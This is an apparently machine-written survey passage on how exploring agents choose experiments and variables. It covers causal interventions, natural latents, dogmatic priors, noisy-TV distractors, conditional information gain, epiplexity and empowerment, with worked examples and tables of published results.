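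Sofia's test can't fail, because she counts an action as an intervention on B only if it has the effects her model predicts. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this rule every causal model that fits the observational data passes every test. A causal model therefore makes testable predictions only if a rule independent of the model determines which actions count as which interventions. Scientists usually have such rules in their protocols and background knowledge. An agent that invents its own variables has to invent the rules too, and two agents could invent different ones.

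With a suitable rule, some variables are unfit for causal use. The classic example is total cholesterol, which includes LDL, associated with more heart disease, and HDL, associated with less. Two people can have the same total but different risks, so setting the total to 200 has no single effect. An agent can discover this if it has several ways of changing the total and sees that they have different effects.

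But many sets of variables pass, at different levels of detail, and Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that there is no unique causal representation. Even a single variable that always equals zero passes. An agent therefore needs a further reason to prefer one set to another.

### Choosing experiments on a causal graph

Researchers have a well-developed method for choosing interventions when the variables are already known. Since about 2001, they have used Lindley's measure to choose interventions by how much information they are expected to provide about the causal graph.

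Suppose three lamps stand in a row, and an agent has observed that the outer two are related only through the middle one. This fits three possible wirings, in which influence runs from left to right, from right to left, or outwards from the middle. If all three are equally likely, the agent needs 1.58 bits of information to identify the right one, and watching for longer provides none of it. Switching the left lamp by hand provides 0.92 bits on average, because it shows only whether influence runs from left to right. Switching the middle lamp provides all 1.58 bits, because the right lamp, the left lamp or both will respond, depending on the wiring.

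*ABCD-Strategy* (2019) proves that, in the limit, the measure selects the interventions that minimize the average logarithm of the number of graphs that remain possible. The measure can also target a single feature of the graph. *Interventions, Where and How?* (2022) chooses both the variable to intervene on and the value to set it to, and *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses the same principle to choose questions for a human expert.

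All of these methods compare graphs over a given list of variables. In the example, the agent already knows that there are three lamps. A camera with a million pixels would instead give it a million variables, none of which would correspond to a lamp. If the agent grouped the pixels badly, it could still calculate the information gain about graphs over those groups, but it could not tell from the score that the groups were wrong.

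*Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts from pixels, but it trains its system on images labelled with the value of every variable. The system then has to find the graph. In a test with simulated dominoes, it recovered the true graph from 1,800 records of interventions, while the same number of extra observations left six links without a direction. Targeting the most uncertain links needed no fewer records than intervening on each variable in turn, so in this test intervening mattered more than how the agent chose its interventions.

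#### CausaLab

Language models can also choose interventions. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places language-model agents in a simulated laboratory with two crystals. In each episode, a new hidden graph and set of equations link properties such as temperature and radiation to a crystal's resonance frequency. The agent reads some earlier measurements, experiments on one crystal by adjusting one property at a time, and then predicts the frequency of the other crystal, which follows the same equations. At every step, it also writes down its current guess at the graph and equation, so the researchers can score its explanation separately from its prediction.

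The two scores often diverged. With six variables and only observations, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of episodes, but its graphs had an F1 score of just 0.47. When it could also intervene, its accuracy fell to 80% and its graph F1 score rose to 0.80. An agent can evidently predict well with the wrong graph, so two agents that make the same predictions may still explain the crystals differently. With seven variables, the same model's accuracy fell to 64%.

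In another test, a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, received the results of a well-chosen series of interventions instead of choosing its own. On four-variable problems its accuracy rose from 48% to 90%, but its graphs got worse. Yang and colleagues conclude that good data can't replace the agent's own choice of experiments, at least for learning the graph.

The agents' main failing was stopping too early. They typically left about half of their permitted interventions unused, in both failed and successful runs. In the failed runs, the final hypothesis usually contradicted measurements the agent had already made. Adding a step in which GPT-5-mini checked its hypothesis against its data raised its accuracy from 48% to 60%. Newer models may well do better on all of these tests. But CausaLab gives its agents the names of the properties and the general form of the equations, so even a perfect score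 wouldn't show that an agent could find the variables for itself.

### The case for convergence: natural latents

People seem to agree on many variables without anyone giving them a list. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that a baby can learn a word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if it had to consider every conceivable meaning. They also cite evidence that different neural networks develop similar internal representations. But networks trained on human text and photographs learn from data that people selected, so their agreement with people is weaker evidence about agents that collect their own data.

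Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that guarantee agreement. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the observations with a latent, a variable in its model that it doesn't observe directly. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once the latent is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
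- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine the latent, and so is X₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. An agent can determine the temperature from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once it knows the temperature, the molecules in one portion give it almost no further information about those in another.

If Alice's latent is natural, Bob can calculate it from any latent of his own that satisfies mediation. By redundancy, Alice's latent equals both a function f₁(X₁) and a function f₂(X₂). Given the value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal, and two independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant. Bob's latent therefore determines Alice's. If Bob's latent is also natural, each determines the other, so the two agents have the same variable under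 different labels.

No condition weaker than redundancy would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, or he could use X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, as redundancy requires.

The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always reveals which side was more common in the first, leaving only 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that side.

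Natural latents don't solve the rotation problem. U and V are independent, so they share no information for a latent to capture, and the only natural latent is a constant. Agents can also agree on an unimportant variable, such as the number on the bench's plate, which is a perfect natural latent between two readings.

An agent that chooses its own experiments may also break the theorem's premises. The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions, but an agent that only pushes blocks has no reason to predict lifts as well as one that lifts them. Alice and Bob must also divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. Both latents must explain everything that the observations share, but an agent with little memory might use a latent that explains only part of it. Finally, a natural latent may not exist, or the agent's actions may destroy it. For example, if the agent drops a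 cold steak into one side of a hot pan, the pan no longer has a single temperature that can be measured on either side.

### The case against: languages and priors

Compression depends on the description language, but the choice of language has a limited effect on prediction. On any computable sequence, the number of mistakes made by an ideal predictor that favours short programs is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program for that sequence. Because of the invariance theorem, two such predictors that use different general-purpose languages eventually agree when given the same sequence, though one may take longer.

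Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such result holds for an agent that acts. They study AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy, they construct a description language that makes AIXI follow that policy for as long as it expects more than some tiny reward.

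The construction uses an imaginary environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but permanently stops giving reward once the agent deviates. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.01. The language makes this environment so simple to describe that the agent assigns it 99% probability. Deviating is then worth at most 0.0099, so the agent conforms whenever conforming is worth more than 0.01. While it conforms, the imaginary environment and the normal one produce the same observations, so the probability stays at 99%. Deviating once would let the agent correct its belief, but it never deviates.

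Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. They show that, for an agent with a finite lifetime, any policy is optimal under some prior of this general kind. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the construction to other classes of environments. These languages are contrived, and a natural one might not cause this problem, but nobody has found a principled way to say which languages are natural.

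The problem is less severe for agents that seek information. An agent with the same 99% belief would expect to gain about 0.08 bits by deviating, since the result would tell it which environment it was in. That is small, but eventually no other action would offer more. If the agent believed that deviating would also end all its observations, it would leave that test until last. Leike and Hutter recommend adding this kind of exploration to AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions another remedy, Thompson sampling, in which the agent occasionally picks an environment at random according to its beliefs and acts as if it were the true one. With these beliefs, it would pick the normal environment about one time in a hundred.

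An agent that relies on its own forecasts of compression progress has no reason to run an experiment if it expects no progress from it, and without the result it may never improve the forecast.

### A physicist and a cook

Suppose a physicist and a cook both study a pan of oil. The physicist describes it by its temperature, which is equally likely to be any of the 16 values from 100°C to 250°C in steps of ten. The cook notes only whether the oil is ready for frying, which means 180°C or more. The physicist's variable carries 4 bits and the cook's carries 1.

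If the physicist and the cook both measure the left and right halves of the oil with thermometers, the case for convergence is strong. Temperature is a natural latent between the two halves. "Ready" is redundant, since either half reveals it, but it fails mediation because two halves that are both ready still share 3 bits of information. The physicist can work out from the temperature whether the oil is ready, but the cook can't work out the temperature from "ready". To explain the readings fully, the cook would have to adopt a variable that determines the temperature.

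A different description language would only delay this. Suppose it takes 600 bits to state a law that predicts the temperature from the burner setting and the time, and the law reduces the bits needed for each reading from 4 to 1. The law starts to save bits after 200 readings. If stating it in the cook's language takes another 3,000 bits, it starts to save bits after 1,200 readings.

But the cook may not own a thermometer. Cooks often test oil by dropping in a breadcrumb to see whether it sizzles. If it sizzles exactly when the oil is ready, then "ready" is a natural latent between two breadcrumbs, and it explains everything they have in common. The physicist's law could save at most 1 bit per breadcrumb, and a rule of thumb such as "wait five minutes on high", which takes 30 bits to state, might save nearly as much. The cook therefore has no reason to adopt temperature, however many breadcrumbs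 go into the pan. The cook and the physicist each have the right variable for their own data, and their variables differ because they ran different experiments.

The cook's two categories may no longer be enough if the cook starts to notice other outcomes. Food browns at 180°C and burns at 250°C, so "ready", like total cholesterol, combines states that have different effects, and the cook will need to add "too hot". Each further outcome that depends on temperature may require another division, which brings the cook's variable closer to the physicist's. But a cook who avoids high flames, believing that they ruin the pan, will never see food burn and can keep the original two categories.

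Agents with the same instruments and actions, and enough varied data, should largely agree on variables like temperature. Agents that choose their own experiments may stop well before they reach that agreement, and their reward affects where they stop. An agent with both a thermometer and breadcrumbs would favour the thermometer if it were rewarded for information gain, because a reading gives 4 bits and a breadcrumb gives 1. If it were rewarded for causal curiosity, it would favour the breadcrumb, because the breadcrumb's outcomes fall into two clear groups, while the thermometer's 16 readings are evenly spaced.

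## Noise, pseudorandomness and learnable trivia

With a thermometer or with breadcrumbs, an agent at least learns something about the oil. But it can also spend its time on a distractor, meaning a part of the environment that earns intrinsic reward but has no bearing on the task by which people judge the agent. Distractors attract agents for different reasons:

- Noise, such as the bench's screen, stays unpredictable however long the agent studies it.
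- Pseudorandom data come from a short program, but they look like noise to an agent without the computing power to work out what the program did.
- Trivia, such as the string on the plate, are easy to learn but of no use.

An agent whose reward keeps it away from noise may still waste its time on the other two.

### The noisy television

Schmidhuber later conceded that his 1990 reward for prediction errors "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that a large error would lead to an improvement, but learning never reduces errors caused by noise. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, therefore built an agent that looked for situations in which it expected to learn something. It estimated how reliable its predictions were and earned reward when that reliability was rising. In a simulated environment with random outcomes, Schmidhuber found that the agent could do better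 than earlier systems, which trained their world models by methods such as random search.

Prediction error stayed popular anyway, because measuring improvement takes much more computation. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used prediction error as the only reward in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. Their agents predicted features of the next image instead of its pixels. Agents that learned these features by inferring their own actions outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. The researchers suggest that game designers tend to put new sights where the player is supposed to go.

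"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" found no trouble with noise in the games, so it tested for the problem in a maze of nine rooms. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, while one that also had a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. Adding a television and an action that switched it to a random channel slowed learning drastically, although some agents still reached the goal reliably after much longer training.

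Features that an agent learns by inferring its own actions leave out whatever those actions don't affect, such as a television that flickers by itself. As *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains, they still include a television whose channel the agent can change with a remote control.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four reasons for a large prediction error. The agent may have seen little similar data, the outcome may be random, the model may lack the information or capacity to predict it, or training may have failed to find the best model. Only a lack of similar data is a good reason to explore. Random network distillation avoids the problems of randomness and limited capacity, because the output the agent has to predict is fixed for each image and its own network can match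 it. An agent rewarded for this prediction error often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

But the images can be random, and every fresh pattern on a noisy screen is a new input to learn. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent using random network distillation spent roughly two to four times as long in a room with a noisy television as an agent that pursued a goal, and it continued to do so even after finding the goal. It also visited 91% of the possible states, compared with the other agent's 36%, but the count included states that differed only in the television picture. The television reduced success rates modestly, by about 11% for the agent using random network distillation and about 8% for the goal-pursuing agent.

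Agents that seek entropy have the same weakness, as does the machine with an alarm that Viteri and colleagues analyse. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still calls robust exploration near noise an open problem. It proposes rewarding learning progress, as Schmidhuber did in 1991.

### Conditional Information Gain

Plan2Explore rewards disagreement among several networks, so it should stop seeking out noise. But it scores each step of an imagined plan separately, so a plan that visits the same unfamiliar corridor 15 times is rewarded 15 times. By the chain rule for information gain, only the first visit should receive a large reward. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) corrects this with a reward called Conditional Information Gain (CIG).

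Five networks predict the next state at each step of the plan. Let K₁₁ and K₂₂ be the amounts by which they disagree at steps 1 and 2, and let K₁₂ measure how far they disagree in the same way at both steps. If s is the estimated noise, the reward for step 2 is

r₂ = log(K₂₂ + s − K₁₂²/(K₁₁ + s)).

The subtracted term is the part of the disagreement that step 1 already covers. In longer plans, the subtracted term covers the overlap with all earlier steps. Suppose K₁₁ and K₂₂ are both 1 and s is 0.1. If the disagreements are unrelated, K₁₂ is 0 and the quantity in the brackets is 1.1. If step 2 repeats step 1, K₁₂ is 1 and the quantity drops to 0.19, so the repeated step scores about 2.5 bits less.

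This isn't an exact measure of information gain. Finding out which of five networks is right provides at most 2.3 bits, so a single observation could use up the whole reward. Joseph and colleagues avoid this by simplifying how they compare disagreements, but they concede that the result no longer bounds the information gain. Without the simplification, a simulated four-legged robot stopped finding new parts of a maze early in training.

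They compared CIG with six other rewards on twelve tasks, with five runs of each. The agents received no task reward. In grid mazes, they counted how often an agent happened to complete the task, and elsewhere they measured the share of possible places, arrangements or subtasks it reached. Five of the tasks added a distractor that the agent could set off. In two mazes, for example, an otherwise useless action gave the floor new random colours. The four-legged robot could change the colours of the maze walls by making one of its control signals large enough.

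The baselines included Plan2Explore, random network distillation (RND) and the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM). Two others were APT, which rewards states far from the others the agent has visited, and E3B, which rewards states unlike earlier ones in the same episode. The last baseline multiplies E3B's reward by Plan2Explore's.

| Task | Without the distractor | With the distractor |
|---|---|---|
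| Seven rooms in a row | CIG first, with about ten times Plan2Explore's successes | CIG first, Plan2Explore second, the rest near zero |
| A key in one room for a door elsewhere | CIG and APT about level | CIG first, Plan2Explore second, the rest near zero |
| Blocked doors and hidden keys | APT first, with about twice CIG's successes | CIG first, Plan2Explore second, the rest near zero |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | CIG first, E3B × Plan2Explore close behind | CIG almost unaffected, Plan2Explore and E3B × Plan2Explore worse, the rest barely left the start |
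| Nine-button puzzle | CIG, APT and ICM about level | E3B × Plan2Explore first |
| Three cubes to rearrange | CIG first by a wide margin | Not tested |
| Table with a drawer, a window and buttons | Plan2Explore and RND finished before CIG | Not tested |

Noise ruined five of the seven rewards in the grid mazes, including APT, which had performed best in the hardest maze. Once the floor could change colour, APT still visited the widest variety of places in that maze but almost never completed the task. In the puzzle, APT needed about ten times as many button presses as CIG to reach similar coverage.

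Joseph and colleagues describe CIG and Plan2Explore as immune to this noise by construction. But Plan2Explore did worse in the robot's maze when the walls could change colour, so the immunity is imperfect in practice. They also cannot explain why E3B × Plan2Explore improved when the puzzle had a distractor. Even so, CIG had at least a 79% chance of beating any given rival on a randomly chosen task. Its advantage over Plan2Explore seems to come mainly from subtracting repetition, since versions without that term learned more slowly in the robot's maze. All the plans were only about 15 steps long, and the amount of computation grows with the cube of the plan's length.

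### Data that only look random

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose the bench's screen shows such a string, and somebody has written the 128-bit seed on the back. After 10,000 looks, the agent has stored a million bits without finding a pattern. It then turns the screen round, reads the seed, and replaces its record with the seed and a copy of the generator, which together take, say, 2,000 bits. The compression progress is about 998,000 bits, more than 60 times the agent's progress from discovering the law of gravity.

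*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) credits this objection to Steve Rayhawk. Schmidhuber meant compression progress to explain what people find interesting. Few people would find this discovery interesting, yet a longer string would make the progress arbitrarily large.

Whether the objection works depends on how the agent counts bits. If only a program's length counts, and programs can run for as long as they need, reading the seed saves no bits, because a short program can store the beginning of the string and try every possible seed until one reproduces it. If running time also counts, at one bit for every doubling, Looks calculates that reading an n-bit seed saves at most about log₂ n bits, or 7 bits here. But no computer could try 2¹²⁸ seeds, so a real agent would collect the full reward. Looks points out that Schmidhuber intended his principle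 for such limited agents.

Information gain is less affected by this problem. An agent that knows the generator gains 128 bits from learning the seed, however long the string is, but that is still as much as it would gain from testing 128 pills at one bit each.

Looks proposes weighting compression progress by the importance of the data, giving no weight to pseudorandom strings and some to things like books and faces. He admits that this is less elegant. It would also work for the plate, if somebody supplied the weights.

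Other researchers have tried to separate structure from randomness without such weights. The sophistication of a string is the length of the shortest description of a set in which the string is a typical member, so it counts the pattern and leaves out the random details. The logical depth of a string is the number of steps that a nearly shortest program needs to produce it. Both measures are low for a string of zeros and for noise. But both are defined without a limit on computing power, so a pseudorandom string counts as the output of a short program even if the agent could never find that program.

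### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, put the limit on computing power into the definition. For a source of data X and a time limit T, let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. The program must be able both to generate data and to calculate the probability of any given data within T steps. The minimum then splits into

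- the epiplexity S_T(X) = |P*|, which measures structure
- the time-bounded entropy H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], which measures whatever still looks random.

In the two-part code, 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time have an epiplexity of 11 bits and a time-bounded entropy of 722 bits. Pure noise has high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign every string the same probability.

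Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator also has nearly maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity for any polynomial-time observer. This answers most of Rayhawk's objection. The agent can learn almost no structure from the screen until it reads the seed. Once the record includes the seed, the best program is the generator itself, so the epiplexity is about 2,000 bits instead of 998,000.

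#### How to estimate it

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks. Storing all of a network's weights would greatly overstate what it has learned, so they measure how much information it absorbs during training. Their simpler estimate compares the cost of each batch of data just before the network trains on it with the cost of the same batch under the final network:

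S ≈ Σ (log₂ 1/P_i(Z_i) − log₂ 1/P_final(Z_i)),

where Z_i is batch i and P_i is the network at that point. This is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If four batches cost 100, 80, 60 and 50 bits at first, and the final network needs 50 bits for each, the estimate is 50 + 30 + 10 + 0 = 90 bits. For noise, the curve stays flat and the estimate is zero. The sum closely resembles total compression progress, except that compression progress also subtracts the size of the final compressor.

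A more rigorous estimate trains a student network on data generated by a teacher network, and adds up the divergence of the teacher's predictions from the student's at every step. It is two to ten times slower than the simpler estimate. The simpler estimate usually gives a value several times larger, but the two generally rank datasets similarly. Both methods search for the network size and amount of training that give the shortest total description within a fixed computing budget.

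#### What the measurements show

One set of measurements used elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of black and white cells in which a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Those three colours can combine in eight ways, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A network received a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later.

| Rule | What it does | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
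|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repeats a simple pattern | Low | Low |
| 30 | Looks random | Almost none | High |
| 54 | Produces patterns that move and collide | High | Medium |

Text had more epiplexity than records of chess games, which had more than small images. Over 99% of the information in the images was random, mostly the exact values of pixels.

The order of the data also mattered. When Finzi and colleagues put the final position of a chess game before the moves instead of after them, both epiplexity and entropy rose, because the network had to infer how the position could have arisen. After further training, networks that had learned from this order solved chess puzzles as well as those that had seen the moves first, and were better at judging which side was ahead.

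More computing power usually reveals more structure, but not always. In another test with rule 54, epiplexity rose with the computing budget and then dropped abruptly. It probably dropped because a network with enough computing power can apply the rule step by step, and the rule is much shorter than a catalogue of moving patterns and their collisions.

### From choosing data to choosing experiments

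Finzi and colleagues proposed epiplexity for selecting training data. An agent choosing experiments would find it harder to use, because both ways of estimating it require a complete dataset and training a network, often many times. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither estimate provides a signal for each batch that takes little compute and could directly guide a network's training.

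The epiplexity of rule 54 stays the same after the agent has mastered the rule, so an agent rewarded for epiplexity alone could watch the automaton forever. The reward would need to count only structure that is new to the agent. Finzi and colleagues define a conditional version of epiplexity that could do this, because it measures the structure in the data given an existing model, but they leave its use to future work. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) instead defines the epiplexity acquired in an episode as a conditional mutual information between the agent's internal state and the hidden structure of its environment. This removes the reward for repetition, but it turns epiplexity back into a form of information gain, which favours the plate over the pill.

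An agent might also raise its score by making its data harder to understand. In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues gave a network a sequence of symbols and the table used to generate it, which showed how likely each of eight symbols was to follow each of the others. Epiplexity was higher when they hid part of the table than when they showed all or none of it, because the network had to learn both to read the table and to estimate the missing entries. An agent rewarded for epiplexity might therefore have a reason to cover part of its camera, or to record the end of a chess game before the beginning.

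The closest existing use may be in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), which applies epiplexity to language models that train on data they generate themselves. The paper argues that this data must be neither too simple nor too hard for the model. That requirement excludes data the model can't learn from, but it can still let in trivia that the model can learn.

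### The plate and the automaton

Most remedies for noise don't stop an agent from choosing to read the plate. An agent rewarded for learning progress or for disagreement among networks still prefers the plate to the pill. CIG prevents a plan from receiving the full reward twice for the same string, but the plan still receives it for the first reading. A hidden test set rewards the agent for learning the string only if the test includes it.

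Epiplexity comes closer to dismissing the plate. A program that describes many readings of the plate can store the string, which takes about 100 bits of program and leaves no entropy, or it can state only that every reading repeats the first, which takes a few bits of program and leaves 100 bits of entropy. The totals are almost equal, so a few bits of program overhead decide whether the string counts as structure. The loss-curve estimate would count it, because a network trained on repeated readings will memorise the string. In a warehouse full of different plates, the strings would count as entropy, and the only structure would be that each plate always reads the same. Epiplexity therefore gives an agent little reason to collect plates, unlike compression progress.

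Now suppose the screen runs rule 54, and each look shows a new random row and the row it produces 48 steps later. An ideal reasoner that knows the screen follows one of 256 equally likely rules can gain at most 8 bits from it, enough to identify the rule. An agent without the computing power to apply the rule 48 times must instead learn how the patterns move and collide, and it can keep finding new patterns for a long time.

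The table gives approximate scores in bits, ignoring small programming overheads. The compression figures for the pill and the plate assume three tries at each.

| Object | Information gain, ideal reasoner | Compression progress, limited agent | Epiplexity, limited agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Plate | 100 | 200 | 0 or 100 |
| Noisy screen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pseudorandom screen and its seed | 128 | 998,000 | 2,000 |
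| Rule 54 | At most 8 | Large | Large |

The automaton ranks above the pill in every column. A better measure of structure might reverse that order, but it couldn't distinguish the pill from a coin hidden under a cup. The agent doesn't know which side of the coin is up until it lifts the cup. The possible results have the same probabilities as those of the pill test, and repeating either test gives the same result. Any score that depends only on the data and the agent's computing power must therefore value the coin and the pill equally. Causal curiosity might well rank the pill above the automaton, because it favours outcomes that fall into two clear groups, but it would rank the coin there too. The pill matters because of its effect on whoever swallows it, which the test result doesn't include.

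A longer record might include people swallowing medicine and poison, and an agent could learn from it that the test predicts who survives, while the coin predicts nothing. This would give the pill an advantage over the coin, but hardly over the automaton, because whether a person survives is still only one bit.

The best argument for favouring structure is that an agent without a task can't know what it will need, and structure learned in one place often helps in another. The pill test is useful only for that pill, but an agent that has learned to follow moving patterns on a screen may learn faster about many other moving things. Finzi and colleagues give some evidence for this. They cite earlier work in which networks trained on automata of the same type as rule 54 did better on later tasks than networks trained on simpler or more random rules. They also reanalysed a method that favours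 training text on which a language model's loss is falling fastest. The method had selected text with higher epiplexity, and the resulting models did better on a set of seven tasks, although nobody had optimised the method for those tasks.

Such results make structure a reasonable guide for an agent with plenty of time and a wide range of possible tasks, but they don't help an agent that has only three steps before somebody takes the pill. Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee success at any particular task, because it measures the amount of structure regardless of its content. In their chess experiment, the extra structure made no difference to performance on the puzzles, even though the training data and the later tasks all concerned chess.

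Another option is to ask a language model what is worth learning. Herrmann and Schmidhuber discuss OMNI, a framework that does this on the grounds that language models have absorbed people's judgements of what is worthwhile from human text. A language model would presumably choose the pill. Herrmann and Schmidhuber object that a machine may learn nothing from things a person would learn from, and that human judgement may be a poor guide in fields people haven't explored. Those are good reasons not to rely on OMNI to find what an agent can learn most from, but they don't count against using it to decide which facts matter to people.

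## Whether agents favour what they can control

The panel of lamps scored zero for information gain and compression progress because the agent already knows how the switches work. But it is the only object on the bench that an agent seeking empowerment would value, since empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes. If agents favour things they can control, like the panel, they may neglect variables that people care about but cannot change, such as the weather or an untreatable disease.

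### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, looked for a measure of advantage that would suit any animal. Sugar gives a bacterium more time to reach new places, status gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money gives a person more options, so they proposed to measure options in general. Counting the available actions would not work, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have different results. They instead treated the agent's actions A as a message and its later observation S as the signal that arrives. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

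E = max I(A;S),

where the maximum is over every possible way of choosing the actions. With k actions to choose from at each of n steps, it is at most n log₂ k bits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) gives the same limit for a version in which the agent can watch the results as it goes.

The simplest cases appear in *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality*: a switch that always works has a capacity of 1 bit, and a channel that always gives the same output has none. The panel has eight working switches, so its empowerment is 8 bits. The pill, the plate and the screen offer only one action each, which leaves the agent no choice that could affect the result, so they score zero. (If looking away counted as a second action, each would score 1 bit, because the agent can tell whether it looked.)

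Noise reduces the score, and so does having different settings that produce the same result. If each switch did the opposite of what it should one time in ten, the panel would score 4.2 bits. If all eight switches controlled a single lamp that lit when an odd number of them were up, the panel would score 1 bit despite its 256 settings.

Empowerment counts only control that the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues point out that a patient has no empowerment over a neuron without noticing some effect of its firing, even if a neurosurgeon can see the patient make it fire. A later paper, *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008), describes the measure as "quantifying the options available and visible to the organism". The options need not be useful. An animal that lives in total darkness and can produce a flash that it sees has more empowerment than one that can't, even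 if the flash doesn't help it.

Empowerment also concerns what the agent could do, which may differ from what it does. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, distinguishes the choice of actions that achieves the maximum from the actions an empowerment-seeking agent takes. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018) explains that such an agent plans a few steps towards the situation where its empowerment will be highest. In a deterministic world, this is the situation from which it can reach the most states in a fixed number of further steps. At the bench, the agent would go to the panel, but once there it would have no particular reason to touch a switch. Empowerment therefore ranks situations, and an agent needs a further criterion to choose an experiment.

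### Control and knowledge

Information gain and empowerment are both mutual information, but information gain concerns something the agent doesn't know, while empowerment concerns the agent's own actions. Biehl and colleagues write both in the same notation and note that an empowerment-seeking agent normally starts out knowing exactly how its environment responds. Such an agent can learn nothing from the panel, even if the panel gives it a lot of control.

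The two are more closely related when the agent still has to learn how things work. Suppose it knows that each of eight switches controls a different one of eight lamps, but not which. There are 40,320 possible wirings, so it needs 15.3 bits of information to identify the right one. If it turns on three switches, it knows that three lamps will light, but not which three. By its own model it controls only the number of lit lamps, from zero to eight, so its empowerment is log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits.

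Three experiments are enough to learn the wiring. The agent first turns on four switches to see which four lamps they control. It then turns on two switches from each group of four, and finally one from each pair.

| Experiments so far | Information gained (bits) | Empowerment by the agent's own model (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 11.3 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 15.3 | 8.0 |

An agent rewarded for each increase in its empowerment would have a reason to learn the wiring but no reason to stay afterwards, but one rewarded for the level of its empowerment would stay at the panel permanently, just as it would keep the controllable display of Viteri and colleagues' alarm machine switched on. The agent rewarded for the level would still resist most distractors that its own actions set off, because an agent that can give the floor random colours controls only whether the colours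 change, not which ones appear.

### Features that leave out the uncontrollable

Even without a reward for control, an agent may ignore what it can't control because the features it uses to describe its observations leave it out. In 2017, two groups of researchers used control to learn such features.

In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) wanted to reward an agent for prediction errors without attracting it to things like leaves moving in a breeze, whose exact positions are hard to predict but don't affect it. They argued that the agent's features should cover things it can control and things it can't control but that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else. The features should omit everything else, including the leaves.

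The intrinsic curiosity module learns its features by inferring the agent's action from the images before and after it, and rewards the agent for errors in predicting those features. With no other reward, an agent got through a significant part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* It then explored later levels faster than an agent that started from scratch.

The training task only partly matches the stated aim. An approaching car matters to an agent in its path, but seeing the car may not help infer whether the agent stepped left or right. Training then doesn't require the network to keep the car in its features. A year later, Burda and colleagues warned that such features might omit important things the agent "cannot immediately affect".

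*Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021) proved that features trained to infer an agent's actions can omit information that the agent needs but can't control. Suppose a sign shows which of two doors hides a prize, and the agent can't change the sign. The agent can infer which way it walked without looking at the sign, so its features may leave the sign out. It will then choose the right door only half the time. In the paper's own example, an agent with such features also gets half the best possible return. Training the features to predict the reward as well doesn't guarantee a solution.

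The other method looks for one feature per controllable thing. *Independently Controllable Factors* (2017) trains each feature f_k together with a policy that should change that feature and no other. For a step from state s to state s′, the selectivity of the feature is

|f_k(s′) − f_k(s)| / Σ |f_j(s′) − f_j(s)|,

where the sum runs over all the features. If an action changes three features by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the selectivity of the first is 0.6, and it would be 1 if the other two had stayed the same.

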